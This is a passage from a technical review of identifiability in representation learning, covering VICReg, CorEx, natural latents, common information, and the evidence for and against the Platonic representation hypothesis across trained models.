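for a up to 1. If r = 0.95, the cost is lowest at a = 1, so the feature keeps its full size. If r is below 0.75, shrinking the feature to a = 1/(4(1 − r)) lowers the cost. With r = 0.5, its standard deviation falls to 0.5.

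Shrinking also weakens the penalty against redundant features, because squared covariances fall with the fourth power of a. The standard weight of this penalty is only 1/25 that of the other terms. Two features that both copy a factor with r = 0.5 then add about 0.755 each to the loss, while a feature that represents a factor with r = 0.3 adds 0.821, so duplicating a strong factor gives a lower loss than representing a weak one.

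In the experiments of Han and colleagues with gamma and Poisson factors, all the correlations were 1/3, so copying one factor in place of another brought no advantage. But copying raised the loss by only about 0.002 above 0.81, so training discouraged it only weakly, and VICReg recovered only about 12%. With a correlation of 0.95 for every factor, by contrast, the features keep their full size, and copying still brings no advantage. The matched encoder also helps, because an invertible network cannot discard a factor altogether. This explanation is untested, since neither paper varies the differences one at a time. Running VICReg on the data of Han and colleagues with correlations of 0.95, or with a much larger covariance weight, could test it.

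### Random signals and nuisance

The recovery theorem assumes that every factor persists to some extent between views. Real observations also contain variation that does not persist, such as the grain in a video. The motion of a ball in gusty wind is unpredictable too, but each gust changes where the ball will be later, whereas the grain in one frame does not affect later frames. Mikulasch and Zenke (2026) prove in *Predictive Self-Supervised Learning Provably Identifies Stochastic Signals Under Nuisance* that training can separate these two kinds of unpredictable variation.

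They assume that each observation depends on a signal s and a nuisance n, and that n has no connection with the context, such as earlier frames, once s is known. The encoder turns the observation into features z, and a second network predicts them from the context. Training minimises the prediction error while keeping the entropy of the features high. If the true signal is Gaussian around its best prediction, with the same covariance in every context, and the contexts are varied enough, then at the optimum

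s = Az + b

for some matrix A and vector b. The proof assigns separate roles to two parts of the objective. Maximising mutual information keeps everything predictable about the signal, but, as with the invertible encoders of contrastive learning, it does not determine how the features represent it. Matching the features to a Gaussian prediction model determines the representation up to an affine map.

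The noise around the prediction must be Gaussian, but the signal need not be. For example, the position of a ball that usually sits in one of two hollows has a distribution with two peaks. The converse of Klindt and colleagues rules out such a distribution for objectives that align white features, but with a learned predictor the position is still recoverable up to an affine map. Some parts of the signal may also be more predictable than others, because A can stretch them by different amounts. The converse therefore does not apply to predictive learning in general.

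The theorem assumes that training reaches the global optimum. Whether it did in Mikulasch and Zenke's experiments depended on how they estimated entropy. With 20 signal factors and 15 nuisance factors, a linear function of the features explained 98–99% of the signal's variance with the two best estimators, but 44% with the worst. One of the two best estimators uses the determinant of the features' covariance matrix, which gives the correct entropy only when the features are Gaussian, as they were here.

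The theorem allows an encoder to keep nuisance information if it has more features than there are signal factors, although the signal still occupies a linear subspace of its own. If the numbers are equal, the signal takes up all the features. In one experiment, pairs of rendered images shared a noisy version of the lighting and background colour, while the object in them changed independently. An encoder with ten features recovered all the signal factors with an R² of at least 0.94 when it used the other good estimator, which works from the gradient of the entropy. However, the object's position along one axis could also be predicted from these features, with an R² of 0.64. With the determinant-based estimator, the encoder kept almost no information about the object, but it recovered the colour of the spotlight, which was part of the signal, with an R² of only 0.57.

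## Latent variables that many observations share

The theorems on two views assume that latent factors exist and address whether learned features match them. Another approach starts from the observations alone, such as the answers to a questionnaire, and looks for one variable that many of them depend on. This variable is also called a *latent*, although an encoder computes it from the data, sometimes with some randomness.

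### Correlation explanation

If sociability is the only thing that links several answers in a personality questionnaire, those answers will be independent among equally sociable people. Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2014), in *Discovering Structure in High-Dimensional Data Through Correlation Explanation*, turned this idea into an objective, *correlation explanation* or CorEx. Let TC(X) be the multi-information of the observations X₁, …, Xₙ, and TC(X|Y) the average multi-information that remains among cases with the same value of the latent Y. CorEx maximises

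TC(X) − TC(X|Y) = I(X₁;Y) + … + I(Xₙ;Y) − I(X;Y)

The right-hand side counts information that several observations share once for each of them but subtracts it only once. Information that belongs to a single observation cancels out, so the objective does not penalise a latent for carrying irrelevant detail. The objective reaches its maximum, TC(X), whenever the observations are independent given Y, and a Y that copies all the data achieves this trivially.

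Ver Steeg and Galstyan limit Y to k values, so Y cannot be a full copy of the observations if k is small. To find several latents, they divide the observations into non-overlapping groups and give each group its own latent. They do not prove uniqueness. If the data come from a tree of hidden variables, the true hidden variables are a global optimum, but other optima may exist, and the algorithm is only guaranteed to find a local optimum.

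*Unsupervised Learning via Total Correlation Explanation* (Ver Steeg, 2017) describes a later version that minimises TC(X|Y) + TC(Y), where Y now stands for all the latents together. The second term discourages giving each observation its own copy, because the copies would be as dependent as the originals. But the objective can still reach its minimum of zero if one latent with enough values copies all the observations and the other latents stay constant.

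CorEx has recovered known structure well in practice. Ver Steeg and Galstyan applied it to about ten thousand people's ratings of fifty statements designed to measure five personality traits. CorEx sorted the statements into the five intended groups. None of the standard methods they tried did so, even when given the number of groups. This is good evidence that CorEx finds groups of correlated answers, but weaker evidence that personality has five factors, since the designers wrote the statements to fit those traits.

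In a collection of newsgroup posts, three latents each picked out all the posts of one frequent author. These authors ended their posts with long quotations, so the same words kept occurring together. The latents explained a real correlation, but one unlikely to interest someone studying the newsgroups' topics.

### Two conditions that make a latent unique

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, obtain uniqueness by adding a second requirement. A *natural latent* satisfies two conditions:

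- *mediation*: the observations are independent given the latent
- *redundancy*: each observation determines the latent by itself

A standard example of a shared latent variable is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. One can estimate it from any sufficiently large region, and once it is known, the detailed state of one region gives almost no information about that of a distant one.

The central theorem is that a latent Λ that satisfies mediation determines any latent Λ′ that satisfies redundancy. For two observations, redundancy means that Λ′ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Mediation means that X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. Since both equal Λ′, Λ′ is independent of itself given Λ, which is possible only if Λ′ is constant for each value of Λ.

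If both latents are natural, each determines the other, so they differ only by a relabelling of values. For a continuous latent, the relabelling can be any invertible function, so temperature and its cube count as the same natural latent.

Wentworth and Lorell motivate the theorem with two people who make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but explain them with different latents. They also prove that only a natural latent is guaranteed to be a function of the other person's latent, whatever it is. The other person might use X₁ as the latent, which satisfies mediation because knowing X₁ leaves nothing about it uncertain, or might use X₂ for the same reason. A latent that is a function of each of X₁ and X₂ separately satisfies redundancy.

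The theorem also has an approximate form. Let ε_med be the multi-information left among the observations given Λ, and let ε_red be the largest uncertainty about Λ′ that remains after seeing a single observation. Then

H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin whose bias is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, flipped in two batches of 1,000. The batches are independent given the bias, so ε_med = 0. Let Λ′ be the majority outcome of the first batch. The second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about Λ′, so by the theorem, the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits.

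The majority outcome is not close to being a natural latent, because it accounts for less than one of the roughly 3.9 bits of information that the two batches share. They share that much mostly because both reveal the bias in much finer detail than the majority outcome does.

### Why the latent needs an entropy limit

A search for natural latents needs an objective. *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* proposes I(X₁;Λ) + … + I(Xₙ;Λ), maximised at a fixed entropy H(Λ). Writing S for this sum, and assuming that Λ is a function of the data, we have

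total redundancy error = nH(Λ) − S

mediation error = TC(X) + H(Λ) − S

At a fixed entropy, raising S therefore lowers both errors. The entropy controls the trade-off between them. A constant latent has no redundancy error but explains nothing. A full copy of the data explains everything, but it usually cannot be determined from one observation.

Without a limit on entropy, the full copy always scores at least as high as any other latent, because no latent can contain more information about an observation than the observation itself. Suppose each of three observations contains the same hidden fair bit c and a private fair bit. The table compares four latents.

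| Latent | Entropy (bits) | S | S minus entropy | S minus twice the entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| constant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| hidden bit c | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| one whole observation | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| all the data | 4 | 6 | 2 | −2 |

Maximising S alone favours a latent that copies all the observations. Subtracting the latent's entropy with weight one gives the CorEx objective, under which the last three latents score equally. The hidden bit scores highest on its own only when the entropy penalty has a larger weight.

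This holds against every possible latent, not just those in the table. Let N stand for the three private bits together. Each observation contributes I(c;Λ) to S, and the private bits add at most I(N;Λ|c) in total, because they are independent. The entropy of Λ is at least I(c;Λ) + I(N;Λ|c). If the penalty is λ times the entropy, then

S − λH(Λ) ≤ (3 − λ)I(c;Λ) − (λ − 1)I(N;Λ|c)

For any λ between 1 and 3, the right side is highest when Λ contains all the information about c and none about the private bits. Reaching the bound also requires that Λ have no randomness of its own, so the only optima are c and its negation. When λ is below 1, the best Λ copies everything, and when λ is above 3, the best Λ is a constant.

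The hidden bit also satisfies mediation and redundancy exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell's theorem gives the same answer without any penalty to tune.

### Two bits that agree 90% of the time

In that example, the private noise accompanied the hidden bit without corrupting it. Now suppose there are only two observations, both fair bits, which agree 90% of the time. Their mutual information is 0.531 bits.

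Redundancy requires f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) in every case that can occur. Since 00, 01, 10 and 11 can all occur, f₁(0) and f₁(1) must each equal both f₂(0) and f₂(1), so the latent is constant. The bits are dependent, so a constant cannot satisfy mediation, and no exact natural latent exists.

Karakasis and Saad review two older definitions of *common information* that account for the missing 0.531 bits. Gács and Körner (1973) defined it as the highest entropy of any variable that satisfies the redundancy condition, meaning that each observation determines the variable by itself. Wyner (1975) defined it as the least information a variable can carry about the two observations while satisfying the mediation condition, meaning that the observations are independent given the variable. The mutual information always lies between the Gács–Körner value and Wyner's, which is the larger unless all three are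 equal.

| Common information (bits) | Same hidden bit, private noise beside it | Bits that agree 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Gács–Körner | 1 | 0 |
| mutual information | 1 | 0.531 |
| Wyner | 1 | 0.873 |

*Two classical answers to what do two variables share* points out that an exact natural latent exists only when all three values are equal. Otherwise, no variable contains exactly the information the two observations share.

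Wyner's solution for the two noisy bits is a hidden fair bit W that each observation copies with an independent 5.3% chance of error. The errors can also be split unevenly, up to the extremes where W equals one observation and differs from the other 10% of the time. All these latents make the observations independent given W, so CorEx with k = 2 gives them all the maximum score of 0.531. They form a continuum, and relabelling their values cannot make them equivalent because X₁ and X₂ differ 10% of the time. Wyner's criterion selects the even split because that W carries the least information about the observations.

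A third observation can make the latent unique. Karakasis and Saad explain a condition due to Kruskal under which a latent that makes the observations independent is unique, up to relabelling, among latents with the same number of values. Three binary observations meet this condition if each depends on a two-valued latent, but two observations never do. If three sensors report a hidden bit and each errs independently 5.3% of the time, any two of them still agree 90% of the time, but the hidden bit is now the only two-valued latent that explains their dependence. Its relation to the sensors is identifiable even though no sensor determines it and no exact natural latent exists. For CorEx with one latent and k = 2, this gives the uniqueness result that Ver Steeg and Galstyan leave out, provided that training reaches the global optimum and such a latent exists.

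### Living with approximation

Even slight noise removes an exact common part. *Two classical answers* starts with two identical fair bits and replaces the second with a fresh coin flip 1% of the time. This reduces the mutual information only from 1 bit to 0.955, but reduces the Gács–Körner value from 1 bit to 0.

The approximate theorem has weaker requirements. If X₁ is the latent, mediation is exact and X₂ leaves 0.045 bits of uncertainty about X₁. Any other latent that satisfies mediation must then determine X₁ to within 0.09 bits. When the bits agree only 90% of the time, the remaining uncertainty is 0.469 bits and the guarantee weakens to 0.94 bits, which is almost no guarantee because X₁ has only 1 bit of entropy.

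*Approximate natural latents have exact prices* derives how the errors constrain one another. It measures redundancy error by what one observation adds about the latent once the other is known, which ignores any randomness in the latent that neither observation reveals. For any two observations and any latent,

I(Λ;X₁|X₂) + I(Λ;X₂|X₁) = I(X₁,X₂;Λ) − I(X₁;X₂) + I(X₁;X₂|Λ)

The last term is the mediation error. If it is zero, the two redundancy errors add up to at least the gap between Wyner's common information and the mutual information. For the two noisy bits, this gap is 0.342 bits.

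For two Gaussian observations with correlation ρ, the gap is log₂(1 + ρ) bits. It approaches 1 bit, or half a bit per observation, as the observations become more alike, but is zero when they are identical. Allowing some mediation error reduces the largest of the three errors, but for nearly identical Gaussian observations that error is still at least about a fifth of a bit.

The gap persists in the coin example because, however many flips the first batch contains, an equally long second batch halves the variance of the estimated bias, which adds half a bit of information about the bias. The bias of a long series of flips is one of the usual examples of an approximate natural latent, yet by this measure its redundancy error never disappears. The error only becomes small relative to the total information that the flips give about the bias, which keeps growing.

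*Gacs-Korner Common Information Variational Autoencoder* relaxes the definition of the common part so that networks can learn it from images and video. The latent may be random, as long as both observations imply the same probabilities for its values. If enforced strictly, this condition would not help with the two noisy bits, because all four pairs occur and the probabilities would again have to be the same for every pair. Training instead penalises differences between the probabilities, so the common part can be approximate. On data with known factors, the method measured the common information accurately.

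### What counts as one observation

All these results assume a fixed division of the data into observations, and the natural latent can depend entirely on that division. Suppose a record consists of four bits, a, a, b and b, where a and b are independent fair coin flips. If each observation contains one a and one b, the natural latent is the pair (a,b), with 2 bits of entropy. If one observation contains both copies of a and the other both copies of b, the observations are independent and the natural latent is a constant. If all four bits are separate observations, no natural latent exists, because only a constant can be computed from each bit separately, and conditioning on a constant leaves the copies dependent.

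Wentworth and Lorell assume that the two people can agree on some division of the observations. An informal introduction to the idea, also called *Natural Latents*, chooses a division that puts many observations in each part. Three flips of a biased coin have no natural latent, because one flip gives too little information about the bias, but two sets of 500 flips do. Grouping observations this way usually improves the approximation.

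In a comment on that introduction, a reader objects that the procedure is circular, because finding the concept "dog" as the latent that many dogs share requires already having sorted the world into dogs and other things. The reply compares the problem to cluster analysis, where the clusters and the assignment of points to them depend on each other. Such mutual definitions usually have only a few separate solutions. The introduction also argues that many divisions give approximately the same latent, just as almost any choice of distant regions in a gas gives the same temperature.

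This is convincing for the gas, where equilibrium makes every large region alike. The four-bit record has no such regularity, and neither argument comes with a theorem for identifying which real data resemble the gas. If the problem is like clustering, it may also have several solutions. The uniqueness theorem applies within one division and gives no basis for choosing between the latents of different divisions.

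Another commenter points out a difficulty with redundancy, which is that no single atom of a dog shows whether it belongs to a dog or a cat; only large groups of atoms do. According to the reply, everyday concepts do need a weaker condition, perhaps that most random samples of 2% of the atoms are enough to recognise the dog. The obvious version of that condition fails, because information can be encoded so that any sample of that size reveals it while any smaller sample reveals nothing. This encoding requires individual parts with enormous entropy, so limiting the size of the parts might make the condition work, though the reply includes this only as a conjecture.

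## Representations compared across training runs and models

The recovery theorems concern latent factors that a researcher has specified in advance. The true factors behind real photographs or text are unknown, so researchers cannot measure how well a trained network's features recover them. They can, however, compare those features with the ones learned in another training run or by a different network.

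### Agreement between runs and agreement with the truth

Nelson and colleagues define versions of statistical and structural identifiability that tolerate a small error ε. Let f and f′ be the encoders from any two training runs that reach the minimum of the loss, and let H be a class of transformations such as rotations. The model is *statistically* ε-nearly identifiable up to H if some h in H satisfies

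‖f(x) − h(f′(x))‖ ≤ ε

for almost every input x. It is *structurally* ε-nearly identifiable if, for every such encoder f, some h in H satisfies ‖h(f(x)) − u(x)‖ ≤ ε, where u(x) stands for the latent factors behind x. In both cases ε limits the worst error, not the average one.

If every run is within ε of the truth up to a rotation, then any two runs are within 2ε of each other up to a rotation. But runs can agree with each other without being close to the truth, which Nelson and colleagues illustrate with a straight line fitted to a curved relation. Suppose x is uniform between −1 and 1, the true factor is x³, and the model can output only a multiple of x. The multiple with the smallest squared error is E[x⁴]/E[x²] = (1/5)/(1/3) = 0.6, so with enough data every run learns 0.6x. At x = 1, they all output 0.6 instead of 1.

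More flexible encoders can also agree on a wrong answer, as in the canonical correlation example where every optimum leaves out brightness.

### Decoders that nearly preserve distances

The main theorem of Nelson and colleagues covers networks in which an encoder f computes features and a decoder g turns them into an output. Training often determines the output uniquely. With squared error, for example, the best output is the average target for each input, so all optimal runs compute the same g(f(x)). The encoder can still differ between runs, because one encoder could output a value p while another outputs p³ and its decoder takes the cube root.

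The theorem limits such distortions by assuming that the decoder stretches or shrinks distances between nearby feature vectors by a factor of at most 1 + L. Any two optimal runs then agree up to a rotation, reflection and shift, with an error of at most

ε = c√(2L + L²) Δ

where Δ is the largest distance between two feature vectors and c depends only on the number of features.

Applying the first run's decoder and then the inverse of the second run's decoder turns the first run's features into the second's and changes distances by a factor of at most (1 + L)². In geometry, a map that nearly preserves distances is known to be close to one that preserves them exactly, which can only rotate, reflect and shift. The proof also requires the features to fill a convex region and the decoder to be smooth and invertible on its outputs.

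The bound is very loose. With three features, c is about 18.8, so ε is smaller than Δ only if L is below about 0.0014. The bound therefore gives no useful guarantee for a decoder that changes some distances by 1%. The theorem is better evidence for what makes runs agree than for how closely they will agree.

Nelson and colleagues tested this dependence with small autoencoders, networks that compress an image and reconstruct it. As they made the decoders distort distances less, the features of paired runs became more similar, even though the reconstructions remained imperfect.

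They also compared pairs of larger pretrained models. The table gives the average distance between matched feature vectors as a fraction of the largest distance, so lower is better. The ICA column shows the error after applying independent component analysis to each model separately, then relabelling and changing signs.

| Pair of models | Relabelling and signs only | ICA | Best rotation | Best linear map |
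|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M (language) | 0.219 | 0.202 | 0.150 | 0.131 |
| Masked autoencoders (images) | 0.197 | 0.145 | 0.109 | 0.036 |
| ResNet-18 (image classifier) | 0.382 | 0.312 | 0.206 | 0.175 |

Rotations aligned the models much better than matching features one by one. ICA achieved 59% of that improvement for the masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of an image, but only 25% for the language models. The absolute errors are harder to interpret because a few outliers can inflate the largest distance and make every error look small, and because Nelson and colleagues fitted and tested the maps on the same inputs.

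### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed that networks' representations become more alike as the networks become more capable, even if their architectures, objectives and types of data differ, and that these representations are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They called this the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, after Plato's prisoners in a cave, who see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, images and text are the shadows.

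Reizinger and colleagues argue in their position paper that identifiability theory can explain the agreement for some self-supervised models. If two methods each recover the same latent factors up to a linear map, their features are linear functions of each other. Many methods that look different, including InfoNCE and ordinary classification, all minimise the cross-entropy between the true distribution of targets and the model's.

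A theorem by Roeder, Metz and Kingma shows how a shared distribution leads to similar features. Suppose a model gives target y the score η(x)·t(y), where η(x) are the features of the input and t(y) is a vector for the target, and converts the scores into probabilities. For any reference target y₀, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of y and y₀ is

η(x)·(t(y) − t(y₀))

Two models that assign the same probabilities must agree on the value of (t(y) − t(y₀))ᵀη(x) for every y. Suppose there are D features, and D targets whose difference vectors t(y) − t(y₀) are linearly independent in both models. If these vectors are the rows of matrices T and T′, then Tη(x) = T′η′(x), so η(x) = T⁻¹T′η′(x), and one model's features are a linear function of the other's. The proof assumes nothing about latent factors, so it doesn't show that the features either model learns match the true factors,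 only that the two models agree up to a linear map.

It also requires both models to predict the same thing, which self-supervised encoders trained with different augmentations do not. Reizinger and colleagues conclude that different sets of augmentations can have different "Platonic ideals".

They list a dozen gaps between theory and practice, of which four bear directly on convergence:

- *Finite data.* Most theorems assume infinite data and batches, and few results say how much is enough.
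- *Optimisation.* The theorems describe the global optimum, but training can stall very close to it, where small differences in loss can separate qualitatively different models.
- *Architecture.* Theory has little to say about initialisation, or about devices such as blocking the training signal in one branch of the network, on which several methods without negatives rely.
- *Augmentations.* Theorems model them as simple random changes to the latent factors, which does not describe heavy crops. Yet the choice of augmentations affects accuracy more than the choice of method.

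### Runs that differ only in their random seed

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that two runs may differ by more than a rotation, even with unlimited data. A simple example is a linear autoencoder that multiplies an input by e to get a feature and multiplies the feature by w to reconstruct the input. Reconstruction is perfect whenever ew = 1. Gradient descent with very small steps keeps e² − w² at its initial value. If that value is 0, training ends at e² = 1, but if it is 1.5, training ends at e² = 2 and w² = 0.5. With several features, each can end up with its own scale, so distances between representations can differ from run to run. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, leads every run to e² = w² = 1.

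In simulations without weight decay, none of 500 pairs of runs agreed on distances within the chosen tolerance, even in the limit of infinite data. With weight decay, runs agreed reliably once there were at least 4,096 training examples. For nonlinear networks trained on 250,000 images, however, all 96 pairs of runs agreed on which images were nearest neighbours even without weight decay, a result Shi and colleagues had not predicted.

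*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compares nine independently trained Pythia-70m language models. It uses a *sparse autoencoder*, which describes a model's internal activity as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. A sparse autoencoder trained on one model failed on the others, doing worse than a constant guess in most layers. After a rotation estimated from a single batch of text, it explained 85–99% of the variance. The rotations were statistically indistinguishable from random ones, so individual features of one model had no counterparts in another.

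### Models that differ in data or objective

The clearest evidence that contrastive models learn similar representations comes from *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (Gupta, Kansal and colleagues, 2026). It compared CLIP, SigLIP and FLAVA, which different groups trained on different data to match images with captions. Once the features were centred, a single rotation fitted to images approximately aligned one model's image features with another's. The same rotation aligned their text features, although images and texts occupy separate regions within each model. Classifying images with one model's rotated features worked about as well as using the other model's own features.

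A short argument explains why one rotation can serve both. Let f and g be the image and text encoders of one model, and f̃ and g̃ those of the other. Suppose both models assign the same similarity to every image and text, and f̃ = Qf for some rotation Q. Then

f(x)·g(y) = Qf(x)·g̃(y) = f(x)·Qᵀg̃(y)

If the images span the feature space, this requires g = Qᵀg̃, and hence g̃ = Qg. Gupta and colleagues prove that the optimal similarities also stay the same, up to a constant, when the training data differ in some ways, provided that images and texts are filtered independently in each dataset. Keeping only captions that fit their images well would violate this condition.

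A different objective can change the geometry even when the data are identical. Shi and colleagues compared InfoNCE with the spectral contrastive loss in a model with finitely many inputs. If an InfoNCE encoder places two inputs at squared distance D, the other encoder places them at

2(1 − e^(−D/2t))

where t is the temperature. At t = 0.5, squared distances of 1 and 2 become about 1.26 and 1.73. The order of distances is the same, so the nearest neighbours are too, but no rotation or rescaling turns one set of features into the other. Even agreement on the order took a great deal of data. For eight test inputs, none of 96 pairs of runs agreed on it with up to about 270 million examples, while 94 of 96 did with 17 billion.

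Reizinger and colleagues reproduce a comparison of ordinary image encoders by Ciernik and colleagues, in which contrastive and non-contrastive methods often learned similar representations. The representations learned by vision transformers were less similar.

### Vision models and language models

The best-known evidence for the Platonic hypothesis comes from comparing nearest neighbours across models. For each of 1,024 captioned images, researchers find the ten nearest images in a vision model's feature space and the ten nearest captions in a language model's, then count how many match. The overlap is greater for more capable language models.

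*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) between models also rises with model size. It compares the similarities of all pairs of inputs and equals 1 when two sets of features match up to a rotation and a common scale. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, attribute much of this rise to chance. CKA between unrelated features increases with the number of features. If each model's features vary along about 200 directions, 1,024 mismatched inputs give an average CKA of about 0.2. Studies also usually report the best-matching pair of layers, and larger models have more pairs to choose from.

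Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions among the images to estimate the score expected by chance, then corrected for it. Across 204 pairs of models, the correlation between CKA and language capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which models converge only on which inputs are close to one another.

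Shi and colleagues object that correcting the best score over all layers can itself remove a trend. In the LLaMA family, the correction changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they fixed the layers in advance and prepared the features as Huh and colleagues had, the corrected trends kept their sign in all four families. But with another common way of scaling the features, the trends for both CKA and neighbour overlap in the BLOOMZ family changed from clearly positive to strongly negative. Because the trends are this sensitive to preprocessing, they are weak evidence for either hypothesis.

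*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that neighbour overlap and CKA differ in the range of distances they cover and in whether they compare relations or distances. It also tests global structure by comparing the shortest trees that connect all the inputs. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the tree edges shared by a vision model and a language model joined nearest neighbours, so this test adds little to what neighbour overlap already measures.

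The agreement is also modest. In Shi and colleagues' tests, vision and language models typically shared 0.9 out of ten nearest neighbours per image among 256 images, where chance would give 0.4. Among 16,384 images they shared 0.085, where chance would give 0.006. This is well above chance, but almost all of an image's closest neighbours still differ between the models. The overlap between language models that differed only in their random seed hardly changed as the set of images grew.

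### Evidence against convergence

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained models. The paper concludes that training makes representations less alike, and that the remaining similarity comes from shared architecture and the statistics of language. It finds the most agreement in the layers that process the input and on problems the models failed to solve.

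High CKA is therefore evidence of learning only if it exceeds the score of untrained models. But the drop in CKA after training does not show that the models learned different things. Random networks can be similar because they pass on many raw properties of the input, and training may replace these with learned features that are less similar across models but still similar.

Even complete agreement between models' representations would not prove the second half of the Platonic hypothesis, that the representations converge on a model of reality. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the representations converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) accepts that models may converge on the same statistics but objects to treating this as evidence that they recover the structure of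 reality. For example, models trained on photographs and captions might agree because of what people chose to photograph and write.

### What interpretability researchers can conclude

Researchers often study a network with a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of features that predicts some property, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. If a second model's features are h′ = Ah for an invertible matrix A, a probe with weights w on the first model gives the same answers as one with weights (A⁻¹)ᵀw on the second. Any property that is linearly readable in one model is therefore linearly readable in the other, and a researcher who has estimated A can transfer the probe. If A is a rotation, the distances between feature vectors and the angles between probe directions are also the same in both models.

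Approximate agreement gives a weaker guarantee than exact agreement. A rotation that explains 95% of the variance could miss a property that accounts for only 1%, so the transferred probe should be tested separately. *Measured or Real?* (2026) fits the rotation between image classifiers on half of the test images and evaluates it on the other half to avoid overstating the agreement.

Agreement up to a rotation does not show that a single feature is a unit of meaning in the model, since another run may spread the same information over many features. *Measured or Real?* notes that even within one model, rotating the last layer's features and its output weights together leaves every output unchanged. Features that pass separately through a nonlinear function cannot be rotated this way, so their axes may be special, but evidence for that has to come from how the network computes, not from agreement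 between runs.

Transferring sparse autoencoders between models has the same limitation. Once a rotation has aligned two models' features, any function fitted to one will work about as well on the other, whether or not it describes meaningful parts. The 85–99% of variance explained in the Pythia models therefore confirms that the rotation aligns the models' features, but not that the dictionary entries are the models' units.

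Nelson and colleagues tested whether the axes selected by ICA are useful. They trained a classifier on features from a masked autoencoder for microscope images of cells, to detect whether an experiment had altered a given gene. The classifier used decision trees, which examine one feature at a time and so depend on the choice of axes. For the gene MTOR, its score on new batches (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) was 0.663 with the original features, 0.690 after whitening, 0.679 after whitening and a random rotation, and 0.705 after whitening and ICA. The ICA axes therefore suit this task slightly better than arbitrary ones, which makes them good candidates for closer study, but the score does not show what any one axis means.
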